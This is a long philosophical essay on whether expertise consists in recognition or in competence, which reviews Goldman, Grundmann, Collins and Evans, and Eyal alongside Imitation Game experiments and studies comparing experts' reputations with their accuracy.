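If recognition is all there is to expertise, then John Brinkley was an expert on impotence for as long as patients came to him. Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher at Cologne (not the sociologist Reiner Grundmann), argues in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that a reputation is neither enough to make someone an expert nor necessary for it. It is not enough because charlatans have one without being competent, and it is not necessary because some scientific geniuses go unnoticed.

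A defender of the constitutive claim can accept that Brinkley was an expert until his patients gave up on him. This is consistent, but it doesn't fit how people talk when they change their minds. When Germany replaced the mark with the euro, nobody concluded that marks had never been money. But a patient who learns that a goat gland cannot cure impotence does conclude that Brinkley never knew how to cure it. He thinks he was wrong about Brinkley, which would be impossible if his earlier opinion had settled whether Brinkley was an expert.

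People sometimes call someone an expert without thinking that the person was right. A historian may write that the best experts in England attended the dying Charles II in 1685, and then describe how they bled and blistered him. Goldman explains this with an idea from the philosopher Richard Holton, protagonist projection, in which a speaker briefly adopts someone else's point of view. The historian is reporting whom the court regarded as experts, and she could add, without contradicting herself, that they were not experts.

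The case of the unnoticed genius needs more care, because real geniuses usually have a few admirers. In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust, sent pages of theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Most of the theorems were true whether or not Hardy recognized them. But some mathematicians in India already thought highly of Ramanujan, so a defender of the view that recognition makes experts could say that he was an expert to them.

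Schüklenk (2024), in *Expertise and Expert Authority*, describes two invented cases. In one, a scientist works on biological weapons for a government that keeps his existence secret, so only a handful of colleagues know what he can do. This case counts against the view that an expert needs the public's recognition, but his colleagues still recognise him. In the other, a murderer is extremely good at killing people without getting caught. Nobody credits him with the skill, and his success depends on that.

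The defender could still say that an expert is someone whom people *would* recognise if they knew the facts. The murderer and Ramanujan then count as experts, and Brinkley does not. But the relevant facts are about what each of them could actually do. This version gives the right answers because it makes expertise depend on competence again.

### The argument from rival audiences

In 2000 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, convened a panel on AIDS that included both mainstream researchers and people who denied that HIV causes the disease. One of the dissidents was Peter Duesberg, an American who had become known for his research on viruses that cause cancer. The government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

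Duesberg and his opponents each had an audience. In *Expertise and Society*, Watson points out that letting reputation decide such cases is a problem because competing groups can create experts independently of any objective criteria. Elsewhere Watson considers what would follow if large parts of a population trusted creationist and Darwinist scholars equally. Both groups of scholars would then be authoritative, even though they contradict each other.

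The defender can avoid the contradiction by making expertise relative to an audience, so that Duesberg was an expert for his followers and the mainstream researchers were experts for theirs. But then the two audiences no longer disagree about who the experts are, just as two people facing each other don't disagree when they point in opposite directions and say "left". The South Africans who argued about AIDS drugs thought they were disagreeing, since one side believed the drugs were saving people and the other believed they were poison.

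This account would also be no help to a woman who had just learned that she had HIV and who belonged to neither audience. She would want to know which group was more likely to be right about the pills. Learning that each group was expert for its own followers wouldn't answer her question, because that would be true whatever the pills did.

Siding with the larger audience doesn't solve the problem. Watson asks how many people would have to trust someone before that person became an expert, and there seems to be no sensible number. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each new follower improves the guru's reputation but adds no evidence that he is right, because none of them has checked his claims. Goldman makes the same point about rumours, which become no more credible when another person repeats them.

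This argument is weaker than the argument from error in one respect, because relative expertise is a coherent idea and sociologists have a use for it. Turner's typology could describe the South African dispute quite well, as a case in which a small group of experts found an audience in the official who controlled the health budget. But the relative notion cannot help anyone choose between experts, which is mostly what people want the word "expert" for.

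### A reputation for what?

Suppose an expert is someone widely believed to be an expert. To understand this definition, we need to know what people believe about that person. By the definition, they believe that the person is widely believed to be an expert, and so on without end, so the chain never reaches a belief about a subject such as medicine or bridges.

Goldman avoids the circle by defining objective expertise first and reputation afterwards. Thomas Grundmann removes it in a way that is fairer to the reputational view. He replaces the word "expert" inside the definition, so that having the reputation means that people think someone's judgements about the subject are better than most people's. The definition then has a definite meaning, and we can ask whether it is true. He thinks it is false, because a charlatan can have the reputation without being an expert, and a genius can go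 unnoticed.

So circularity alone does not refute the reputational view, but its defender must still say what experts have a reputation for. Once he says it is better judgement, he has accepted that better judgement is different from reputation, and the argument from error applies.

The philosopher John Searle offers another way out in his account of money. Something is money partly because people think it is money, which looks like the same circle. Searle thought it harmless because we can replace "money" with a description of what people do with it, such as exchanging it for goods and saving it. Similarly, we could say that an expert is a person whose word people accept on some subject. Steve Fuller defends a similar view in *Expertise as a Form of Knowledge*. He wants a "clean" account of expertise as a social role and accuses Quast of mixing it with an account based on competence.

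A clean account of this kind isn't circular, and it is close to the definition of expert status. But expertise differs from money in an important way. A baker accepts a banknote because the butcher will accept it from him, and he needs no further reason. A patient accepts a doctor's word because she thinks the doctor probably knows what is wrong with her. If she found out that everybody trusted this doctor only because everybody else did, she would no longer have that reason, whereas the baker could learn the same about banknotes and still accept them. The role of expert exists because people believe that those who fill it are competent.

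### Defining expertise by true belief

Goldman instead defines an expert by the truth of her beliefs. In his first version, from 2001, an expert has more true beliefs about a subject, "and/or" fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Most of the criticism concerns the "and/or."

Imagine a field that consists of 1,000 questions. The numbers below are invented.

| | Right | Wrong | No opinion |
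|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Ordinary person | 15 | 10 | 975 |
| Person who believes whatever she hears | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Person who holds only a few safe opinions | 5 | 0 | 995 |
| Sceptic who refuses to form opinions | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If having fewer false beliefs is enough to make someone an expert, the sceptic counts as one. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* gives the example of a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything in conventional medicine. She has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, and the oncologists testing it probably have several, but a patient with questions about the drug should ask the oncologists. If an expert needs both more true beliefs and fewer false ones, the specialist fails, because she has 80 false beliefs and the ordinary person, who takes no interest in the subject, has only 10.

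Following other critics, Croce drops the condition about false beliefs. Without it, the person who believes whatever she hears qualifies, although she is wrong more often than right. Goldman suggests in a footnote to his later paper that experts might need only a high ratio of true to false beliefs, but the person with five safe opinions has a perfect ratio.

Thomas Grundmann repairs the definition by requiring an expert to be able to answer many questions on the subject and to do so reliably. She must be better at this than most people at the time, and also good enough by a fixed standard. Of the people in the table, only the specialist qualifies.

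The fixed standard is controversial. Goldman wants one because otherwise an astronomer who has just discovered a planet, and knows three facts about it, would be an expert on that planet. The philosopher David Coady thinks it is unnecessary. Croce illustrates Coady's side with Emma, who lives in a closed community led by a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. She can tell her neighbours many true things that they could not find out otherwise. Croce argues that if the point of experts is to help laypeople, Emma is one. It seems right that her neighbours should listen to her and not to the healer, but this is a poor reason to call her an expert, because they might then rely on her for things she cannot do, such as surgery.

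Even the repaired definition counts Max, another of Thomas Grundmann's invented examples, as an expert. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, answers any question Max asks. Max can therefore form many true beliefs about mathematics very reliably, yet hardly anyone would call him a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that an expert must have more evidence about the subject than most people, reason from it better than they do, and be good enough at judging the subject because of this.

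He considered requiring that experts understand why their answers are right, but rejected this because Ramanujan reached correct results without proofs. The example may not show much, because Ramanujan may have had reasons that he didn't keep. Paper was expensive, so he worked on a slate and copied mainly the results into his notebooks.

### Defining expertise by what experts can do for others

In his later paper, Goldman moved closer to the view that expertise is social, partly in response to Quast, who explains expertise by the function it performs for clients. He now defined an expert in a subject as someone with the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems or carry out tasks that those people could not manage alone. The expert can do this by passing on knowledge or skill.

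Goldman's definition mentions other people but not their opinions, so his newcomer whom nobody in town has heard of still counts as an expert. Truth still has a role in his theory, because he thinks true beliefs explain an expert's capacity in most cognitive subjects.

Critics answer that the ability to help people is separate from expertise. Goldman concedes in a footnote that expertise does not guarantee the ability to teach. Thomas Grundmann imagines a scientist who can no longer speak or write after a stroke but still thinks clearly about her subject. She can't help anyone, but it would be strange to say that the stroke ended her expertise. Conversely, a good schoolteacher may help hundreds of people with the little chemistry he knows.

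Croce prefers to define experts by their capacity to contribute to the progress of their discipline. This definition handles the case of the schoolteacher, but not those of the stroke patient or the wine expert who has never contributed to any science. Mathematicians have also helped biology make enormous progress without becoming biologists. Cases like the stroke patient's are probably a problem for any definition by function, because such a definition counts people as experts for what they can do for others, and a person can lose the means to help while keeping the knowledge.

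### When a whole field is mistaken

William Farr, the leading medical statistician in Victorian Britain, knew more about cholera deaths than almost anyone alive. In 1852 he showed that in the London epidemic of 1849 the death rate fell steadily as the ground rose above the Thames. He blamed bad air over the river, in line with the miasma theory that most medical men then accepted. John Snow, a London doctor, had already correctly argued that people caught cholera by swallowing something in contaminated water. People in low-lying districts died more often largely because they drank worse water. By the epidemic of 1866, Farr had accepted that water was important.

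If we define expertise by true belief, it is hard to say whether Farr was an expert on cholera in 1852. He had a great many true beliefs about it but was wrong about the question that mattered most. For such cases, Goldman distinguishes between a field's primary and secondary questions. Primary questions are those its researchers mainly want to answer, such as how cholera spreads. Secondary questions concern the state of the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense does well on both, but Goldman allows a weak sense in which knowledge of the secondary questions is enough.

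In the weak sense, Farr counts as an expert, but so does an astrologer who has read everything other astrologers have written. Thomas Grundmann's account seems better. He treats weak expertise as ordinary expertise in a narrower subject, the literature. On this view, the astrologer is an expert on astrological books, and Farr was an expert on who died of cholera, where they died and what his colleagues thought about it, but not on its cause.

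Narrowing the subject also helps with the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who thought the sun went round the earth. Thomas Grundmann counts him as an expert in his own time, but says that Franz Gall, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, never was one. The difference is that Ptolemy's tables gave fairly good positions for the planets, whereas nobody could ever judge character competently by feeling a skull. Gall was a capable anatomist of the brain, though, so he too was an expert, but on anatomy.

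True beliefs can also come from luck. In ancient Greece, Democritus held that everything is made of atoms, and he may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries. But according to *What Do Experts Know?*, that wouldn't make him an expert on the composition of matter. He had no way to test the idea. Goldman could exclude lucky guesses by requiring that experts also have good evidence. He hesitates because some philosophers think that what counts as good evidence varies between systems of rules, which would bring back something like the problem of rival audiences.

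Defining experts by truth also means that we may not know who they were until long after they have died. Goldman accepts this ("such is life"), and he is right that a fact can exist before anyone can establish it. But the London officials who had to decide what to do about cholera could not wait, and the medical consensus would have misled them, as Turner argues consensus must when a whole field is wrong. Thomas Grundmann notes that agreement among experts is good evidence for laypeople only if the experts judge independently and the laypeople already know who the experts are.

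### The 2025 exchange

In 2025 the journal *Diametros* published an argument by Giubilini and colleagues that experts on public matters need the public's trust, together with several replies. Giubilini and colleagues begin from the problem the London officials faced. If experts are the people with true beliefs, we can identify them only if we already know the truth. Often we don't, and if we did, we wouldn't need experts. In practice, we think a claim is true because an expert makes it, rather than thinking someone is an expert because their claims are true. Giubilini and colleagues conclude that we cannot separate being an expert from being trusted as one.

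They also reject as insufficient Collins and Evans's view that expertise depends on mastering a field from within. They argue that the field must also matter to somebody, which is why it sounds odd to claim expertise in alchemy or in what one had for breakfast.

The main argument draws a conclusion about what an expert *is* from a premise about how we *find out* who is one. A doctor may be able to find out whether a patient has a certain disease only by a test, but having the disease is not the same as testing positive. The point about breakfast shows at most that an expert's subject must matter to people. The public cares a great deal about biological weapons, even though it has no opinion of Schüklenk's secret scientist.

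Giubilini and colleagues consider it a serious problem when the public loses trust in public health experts. Watson points out that if people whom the public does not trust are not experts, the public can never distrust its experts, and nothing is lost when trust disappears. Before raising his objections, he therefore reads the paper more charitably, as saying that experts have authority when laypeople perceive reasons to trust them. The paper gives some support for this reading, since at one point it defines expertise as having features that *warrant* trust. Features can warrant trust that nobody gives, so under this definition Cassandra would count as an expert even though nobody believed her.

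Watson's first objection is that the paper gives too little reason to abandon objective accounts. Giubilini and colleagues dismiss agreement among experts as a kind of majority rule that bad incentives can corrupt. Watson replies that a consensus formed through years of training, independent review and criticism carries more weight than a simple vote. When experts disagree, as the British and American vaccine committees did over children, he thinks everyone should suspend judgement, including other experts. Even if the American officials had been humble and open and the British advisers the opposite, he argues, that would not have shown that the vaccine was safe for children.

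This last point is persuasive, though the case may not be the deadlock that both sides assume. *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice* (2025), in the same issue, argues that the main problem was that people never made clear which benefits should count, and for whom, when deciding whether to vaccinate children, rather than scientific dissent. The British committee had found a margin of benefit but thought it too small to justify vaccinating every healthy child. A parent who knew this would not have had to suspend judgement about everything, because part of the dispute was about how large a benefit a national programme needs.

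Watson also objects that public trust adds nothing to what people ought to believe. Experts set the terms of a debate and the methods for settling it. Even a person who thinks a laboratory made the COVID-19 virus as a weapon relies on experts for the idea of a virus. If we found that the defenders of miasma theory were more honest and humble than the defenders of germ theory, we should still believe germ theory.

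Watson is less convincing when he turns to policy. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic, but dropped the plan after environmentalists campaigned against it. Watson, citing Harry Collins, says all parties later agreed that sinking it would have been better for the environment. Greenpeace did apologise for greatly overestimating the oil left on board, but it went on opposing the dumping of such structures, and in 1998 the governments of the region agreed to ban the practice in nearly all cases. Part of the dispute was about whether companies should dump waste at sea at all, and Shell's engineers had no special competence on that question.

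His remaining objection is that openness, which Giubilini and colleagues recommend, may not produce trust. In 2009 hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and much of the public mistook normal scientific conversation for fraud. The example also gives some support for openness, because an official review cleared the scientists of dishonesty but criticised them for not being open enough beforehand. Schüklenk also doubts we know whether more candour about COVID-19 vaccines would have raised or lowered confidence. He suspects sceptical people choose whichever expert agrees with them. Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, shifts attention from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions.

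Doubts about openness affect Giubilini and colleagues' advice but not their definition. If authority simply is trust, then what causes trust is a separate question, as Watson concedes.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish competence from expert status and cognitive authority. Competence does not need public recognition, as the examples of the murderer and the weapons scientist show, and to that extent Watson and Schüklenk are right. Expert status needs an audience by definition. Cognitive authority needs one too, and Schüklenk accepts that recognition matters in practice for experts who advise on policy. Giubilini and colleagues are therefore right about the power to be believed, but they present their claim as one about expertise.

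That leaves the right to be believed, which depends on the evidence listeners have about the speaker. Recognition can play a part here without being sufficient. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger. On this definition, a speaker is an authority for a listener only if the listener correctly believes that the speaker is able and willing to help them learn about the subject, and the speaker is much better placed than the listener. Brinkley was therefore no authority for his patients, because their belief about him was false. Cassandra knew what would happen to Troy, but she was no authority for the Trojans because they had no such belief about her.

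### How far the arguments reach Turner, Carr and Eyal

None of this counts against Turner's main thesis, which is about why the public accepts some experts and whether that acceptance is legitimate in a democracy. Turner can agree that Brinkley had an audience but no cure. Goldman treats Foucault and Habermas as debunkers of expertise, relying on Turner's essay to summarize them. He replies that if what so-called experts say is false ideology, they are not experts, and society needs better ones. Turner's reply to them, that the public can refuse expert claims, doesn't depend on whether the experts are right.

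Carr's account is more vulnerable to the argument from error, because an astrologer's apprentice can go through all four processes that she says constitute expertise. The argument refutes her if by expertise she means competence. If she means the standing and manner of an expert, it doesn't, but then we need another word for being right. The circularity argument doesn't apply to her account, because she defines expertise by what performers do, not by what people believe about them.

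Eyal agrees with Goldman that expertise is more than an attribution. Goldman later defined expertise by the problems a person can help others solve, which is close to Eyal's interest in what it takes to get a task done. They differ over where the capacity is located. Goldman places it in a person, although he allowed in 2001 that an expert may use "some external apparatus or data-banks" to find an answer.

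If an expert may consult a database, it is not obvious why Max can't count as an expert by consulting his friend Andrew, a mathematician. Thomas Grundmann answers that Max can't reason from mathematical evidence himself. For Eyal, the two friends are a small network that answers mathematical questions very well, and if Max does the talking, a stranger may well take him for the mathematician.

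## Can a social account tell competence from recognition?

The Cardiff sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans disagree with both Goldman and Eyal about where expertise comes from. They think people become experts by spending years among those who already know the subject, much as children learn a language from the people around them. In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, Collins (2018) makes no distinction between acquiring an expertise and being socialised into the group that has it. On this view expertise is social, but it doesn't depend on other people's recognition. A student who has worked in a laboratory for years has picked up much of what the people there know, whatever outsiders think of her.

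In the 1970s Collins was one of the first to apply something like Bloor's symmetry rule to working scientists. But Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argued that such work had left sociologists unable to tell experts from non-experts. Sociologists could describe how the label "expert" moved between institutions, but could not explain why a government should prefer one adviser to another. Some colleagues thought the experts in a dispute could be identified only in hindsight. Collins and Evans answered that governments have to choose their advisers before the dispute is over. They therefore proposed treating expertise as real, and as more than "the play of competing attributions".

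### Talking and doing

Collins distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialist field, from interactional expertise, mastery of the field's language without that ability. He drew the distinction from his own experience with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. He began studying them in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He couldn't do their calculations or help to build their instruments, but by the end of the decade he was joining in their technical arguments.

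*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans 2015) prints part of one such argument, from 2000. Barry Barish directed LIGO, an American project with detectors four kilometres long. He told Collins that physicists had already reduced the noise in a 40-metre prototype to the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. The large detectors would also need power recycling, a way of building up the laser light. Collins asked whether the prototype had used it, and it hadn't. He then asked whether power recycling might add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it might, though he thought such noise was a boring engineering problem and not a fundamental obstacle. In his notes on the transcript, Collins challenges readers who think they have understood the physics to guess his question before reading on.

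Managers depend on the same ability. Gary Sanders, who managed the LIGO project, agreed that it was central to his job because he had to make decisions that would convince specialists whose work he didn't do himself.

Collins thinks this kind of understanding can in principle be complete. The idea goes back to an argument about artificial intelligence, in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent as people are because they lack human bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, answered with the case of the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins sided with Lenat on this point. He argued that creatures whose knees didn't bend would have no word like our "chair", but that one of them could learn what a chair is if it grew up talking to people who sit. He and Evans later proposed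 the deliberately bold hypothesis that a person who has talked with practitioners for long enough can do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses only language.

### The Imitation Game

They test the hypothesis with a version of the game that Alan Turing proposed for machines in 1950. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one who also belongs to the group and one who is pretending to. The judge then tries to tell which is which.

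In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) used colour-blindness to test whether people can pass as members of a group whose talk they have learned. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colours all their lives, so they should be able to pass as people who see colours normally. People with normal vision have rarely spent long among the colour-blind, so they should do worse at pretending to be colour-blind. As predicted, judges couldn't tell full members of a group from people who had long shared its talk, but they could spot people who hadn't.

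Collins and Evans expected the hypothesis to fail for people who had been blind from an early age, but it didn't. Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. Cardiff University reported that people could pass as blind only about 15 per cent of the time.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) ran an independent version in *The Modified Imitation Game*. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges decided which of the 32 descriptions were genuine. The scores below measure how well each set of judges distinguished genuine descriptions from pretended ones, where zero means they did no better than guessing.

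| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 (no better than chance) |
| 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get about | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 sighted people who rarely met anyone blind | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges were the best at spotting sighted pretenders, as Collins and Evans would predict. Specialists did better at this than the other sighted judges, but the difference could have been chance. Sighted judges also spotted blind pretenders more often than chance, although those pretenders had heard sighted people talk all their lives. That result is weak evidence against the bold hypothesis, because the judges couldn't ask questions of their own and the study had only sixteen people describing a single activity. Length may also have given some pretenders away,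 because the genuine blind accounts averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations 184.

Collins has played the game himself twice, and *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) reports both results. The first time, a gravitational-wave physicist asked Collins and a second physicist in the field seven technical questions. Nine more physicists in the field read the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

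Collins was only one pretender, and a very unusual one, having spent nearly a decade among the physicists. The rules also banned mathematical questions, and the organisers edited out signs of personal style. Alan Sokal, a physicist known for getting a nonsense article into a cultural studies journal in 1996, was struck by Collins's skill in physics, but Collins records that Sokal doubted it would be enough for more ambitious sociology.

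By 2015 Collins was going to only about one of the physicists' meetings a year, and he repeated the test to see how much he had lost. It had eight questions, such as what kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground. Markers gave each answer one to four points without knowing who had written it, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
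|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The gravitational-wave physicists gave Collins nearly as many marks as they gave their own colleagues, and far more than they gave astronomers from the same department. The two social scientists gave everyone about the same. Collins infers that the public is very easy to fool, because all experts look the same to it. Two markers are weak evidence about the public, but physicists from outside the field also struggled. Collins later asked two at another university to mark the answers, and one of them marked almost at random.

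Collins had also been sure that the physicists had answered the question about underground detectors incorrectly, but after many inquiries he found that his own answer was out of date. Ten years earlier, physicists had worried that moving air would change the gravitational pull on the mirrors. They now thought that small ripples in the ground mattered more.

### What the games cannot test

An Imitation Game ends in an audience's verdict, as ordinary recognition does, but its judges usually belong to the field and don't know whose answers they are reading. A diploma or a confident manner therefore can't influence them. John Brinkley attracted many patients, but he would have done badly in a game judged by competent surgeons. The game is a good test of whether someone has learned what a group knows, but it can't show whether the group is right.

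Collins accepts that, on his definition, an expert can be wrong, and two physicists can contradict each other without either being less of an expert. By the same definition, alchemists were experts in alchemy, and astrology is a speciality just as astronomy is, though only astronomy is generally believed to work. The definition excludes only what people can do without being socialised into anything, such as wearing brown shoes.

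Collins's definition avoids the problem that William Farr poses for Goldman. It counts Farr as an expert on cholera in 1852 because he belonged to the group that studied it, even though he was wrong about its cause. But the definition doesn't help someone decide whether to consult an astrologer, since an astrologer could pass an Imitation Game judged by other astrologers.

To make up for this, Collins and Evans propose that most citizens have a separate ability to judge between kinds of expert. It lets people prefer astronomers to astrologers, or discount a scientist whom a tobacco company pays for favourable results. This can be reconciled with the claim that all experts look the same to the public, because a person can know who pays a scientist without following the science. But then the public is relying on the same outside signs as Turner's audiences, and Collins's theory of socialisation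 adds nothing to them.

Insiders also go by reputation. Most physicists had long rejected Joseph Weber's early claims to have detected gravitational waves when, in 1996, he published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins read it, asked around the field, and found no one else who had. To an outsider the result looked like it might win a Nobel Prize, but physicists thought so little of Weber by then that they ignored it. Collins counts knowing whom to ignore as part of a physicist's expertise. The habit saves time, and Weber was probably wrong, but it could also lead a field to overlook someone who was right.

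### Who certifies the sociologists?

Collins and Evans wanted their categories to guide public decisions. They would let people with real experience of a subject contribute to technical questions, with or without certificates, but would not let everyone do so. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) compares three ways of judging who qualifies. Requiring credentials would exclude people like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who had none, and requiring a track record would exclude anyone new to a public dispute. Collins and Evans think experience is the best criterion, though it doesn't guarantee competence. On their account, the farmers had contributory expertise, and the government's scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to absorb what the farmers knew.

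Robert Crease reported in Physics World in 2007 that some sociologists thought this proposal undemocratic and elitist. Three scholars had already replied to it in 2003, in the journal that published it. Sheila Jasanoff, of Harvard, objected that institutions shape what counts as expertise, and do so differently in different countries, so sociologists can't simply find it and sort it into types. She also thought citizens take part in technical decisions to hold experts to account, not only to supply missing knowledge. Brian Wynne, whose study of the sheep farmers Collins and Evans had reinterpreted, argued that they took for granted what the question was, when public controversies are often about what the question should be. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, emphasised that people construct expertise in particular situations, which makes its categories hard to fix beforehand.

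Collins and Evans replied that a public decision has a political phase and a technical phase, and that they wanted to limit participation only in the technical one. This answers much of Jasanoff's point about accountability. It answers Wynne less well, because someone has to decide which questions belong to which phase. The Brent Spar dispute arose partly because Shell and its critics disagreed about which question they were settling.

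Eyal objects that sociologists who certify real expertise are claiming to be experts on expertise, and somebody would then have to certify them. Other sociologists can't do this without disagreement, as the replies of 2003 showed. If a sociologist rules in a dispute over a pesticide that farmers qualify as experts and campaigners don't, the campaigners will distrust the sociologist too. Collins and Evans openly claimed the role of certifying expertise, writing that sociologists of knowledge should be ready to take their place as experts on knowledge.

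I think Eyal is right that this makes sociologists poor judges of who is competent. But some people can still be more competent than others even when there is no agreed judge. The objection also has less force against the Imitation Game, where members of the field do the judging and sociologists only organise it.

A reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) raised what I think is a harder problem, which is that the scheme makes sense when one speciality is clearly the relevant one, but not when several contest the same question. The reviewer's example is Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Thousands of families sued its manufacturer, claiming it had caused birth defects, and one case reached the US Supreme Court in 1993 as *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Judges had to decide whether to hear evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments, the drug's chemical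 structure and a reanalysis of the epidemiological studies.

A toxicologist could pass a game judged by toxicologists, and an epidemiologist could pass one judged by epidemiologists, but a judge could not learn from either result what the drug does to a human embryo. The epidemiologists had the best claim to be heard because of their evidence, not their socialisation. They had studied women who took the drug, and more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not found that it caused birth defects.

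### Better and faster at what?

Eyal declines to certify anyone as an expert, but when he asks what it takes to do a task better and faster, he assumes that people can tell a better performance from a worse one. Astrology is easier to deal with on this standard than on Collins's definition, because the test is whether the astrologer's predictions come true.

But somebody has to define the task. Lovaas counted his therapy as a success when an autistic child reached normal schooling and a normal IQ. Many autistic adults have since objected that therapy in his tradition trains children to suppress harmless habits, such as flapping their hands, because other people find them odd. Lovaas's network did better than the institutions had at making autistic children resemble other children, but his figures are much weaker evidence that it helped autistic people live well. The people who could best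 judge the result had no part in choosing the measure.

Eyal's two questions, who controls a task and what it takes to do it, are harder to separate than he suggests, because the mandate that Hughes thought professions claim usually includes the right to define good work. The Los Angeles police, for example, had written their own standard for the proper use of force, so Sergeant Duke could use it to defend every blow.

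People have to define a task before they can judge performance on it, but once they have, whether a network does it better than its rivals is not a matter of opinion. Eyal's standard works best for weather forecasts, because nearly everyone agrees on what a forecast is for and finds out the next day whether it was right. It is less useful where people disagree about the task or won't see the result for decades.

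### Recognition and accuracy, measured separately

Where questions have right answers, researchers can check how well recognition predicts who gets them right. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, did this with 123 people at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants worked in fields such as quarantine, public health, frog biology and weed ecology, and ranged from novices to people with 50 years' experience. Each gave a short account of their career, then privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would do in a test. The researchers then asked each group between five and ten factual questions from its own field, with answers taken from sources such as regulators' databases and experimental results not yet published.

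The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Across all the workshops, the correlation between people's scores for themselves and their colleagues' scores for them was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This held even in workshops where most participants had only just met. Colleagues gave higher scores to people with more years of experience.

But those scores were a poor guide to the test results. None of the six groups showed a statistically significant correlation between a person's standing and the accuracy of their answers, before or after the group discussed the questions. Standing was no better a guide when the participants already knew one another professionally.

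Standing may have had a weak connection with accuracy that the groups were too small to detect reliably. They had between 13 and 25 members, and a group of 20 needs a correlation of about 0.44 to reach significance. In one group of 20, the correlation between standing and accuracy was almost exactly that. Nine of the twelve correlations were positive, and the average weighted by group size is about 0.18, which would explain roughly 3 per cent of the differences in accuracy. Everyone at the workshops also had some connection with the subject, so the study doesn't show that someone without one would have done as well.

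A later study used similar methods with 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports no clear difference in accuracy by title, employer, age or previous experience giving expert advice on the reef. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better at judging how sure to be. These findings support Burgman and colleagues on credentials, but the study did not test whether peers' opinions of a person predict that person's accuracy.

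From the 1980s until 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts of political and economic events from 284 people who commented or advised on such matters for a living. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that on average they did no better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Specialists were no more accurate about their own region than well-informed people from other fields. Students who had read only a short briefing did worse than both, so some knowledge helped. The forecasters whom the media consulted most tended to be less accurate than the obscure ones. Tetlock's explanation was that journalists like people who explain everything by one big idea and don't hedge, and that such people forecast badly.

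Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with fame on that scale. Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten, who studied sports predictions on Twitter, found in 2013 that confidence won a pundit more followers than accuracy did. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked out the most accurate 2 per cent of their volunteers each year. Most of them stayed well ahead the following year, so their success wasn't just luck. Few had any public standing in foreign affairs. The tournament's questions usually closed within a year or so, whereas most forecasts of AI catastrophe take longer to resolve.

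Recognition tracks competence better when the people who give it have seen the work, as the Michigan surgeons had when they rated videos of operations. Scott Stickel found in 1992 that when fund managers voted for the best American stock analysts, the winners forecast company earnings more accurately than other analysts. But Douglas Emery and Xi Li studied the same kind of vote in 2009 and thought it was largely a popularity contest. Analysts get prompt and public feedback, so if recognition tracks accuracy only loosely in their field, we should expect an even weaker link where feedback is slow.

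Courts could ask for this kind of evidence but often don't get it. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examines the reports and testimony of 11 experts in an Australian case. Only three gave any information about how well they could do what they claimed. One of the three, a bloodstain analyst, classified some stains in the witness box and then had to concede that eight spots previously identified as blood were not blood.

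### Which standard each account can use

Burgman and colleagues could compare status with accuracy because they already knew the answers to their questions. Using their findings requires some idea of a right answer that doesn't depend on who is recognised, and the constitutive claim provides none. If that claim is true, the people whose colleagues scored them highest were the greatest experts in the group, and the test measured something other than expertise.

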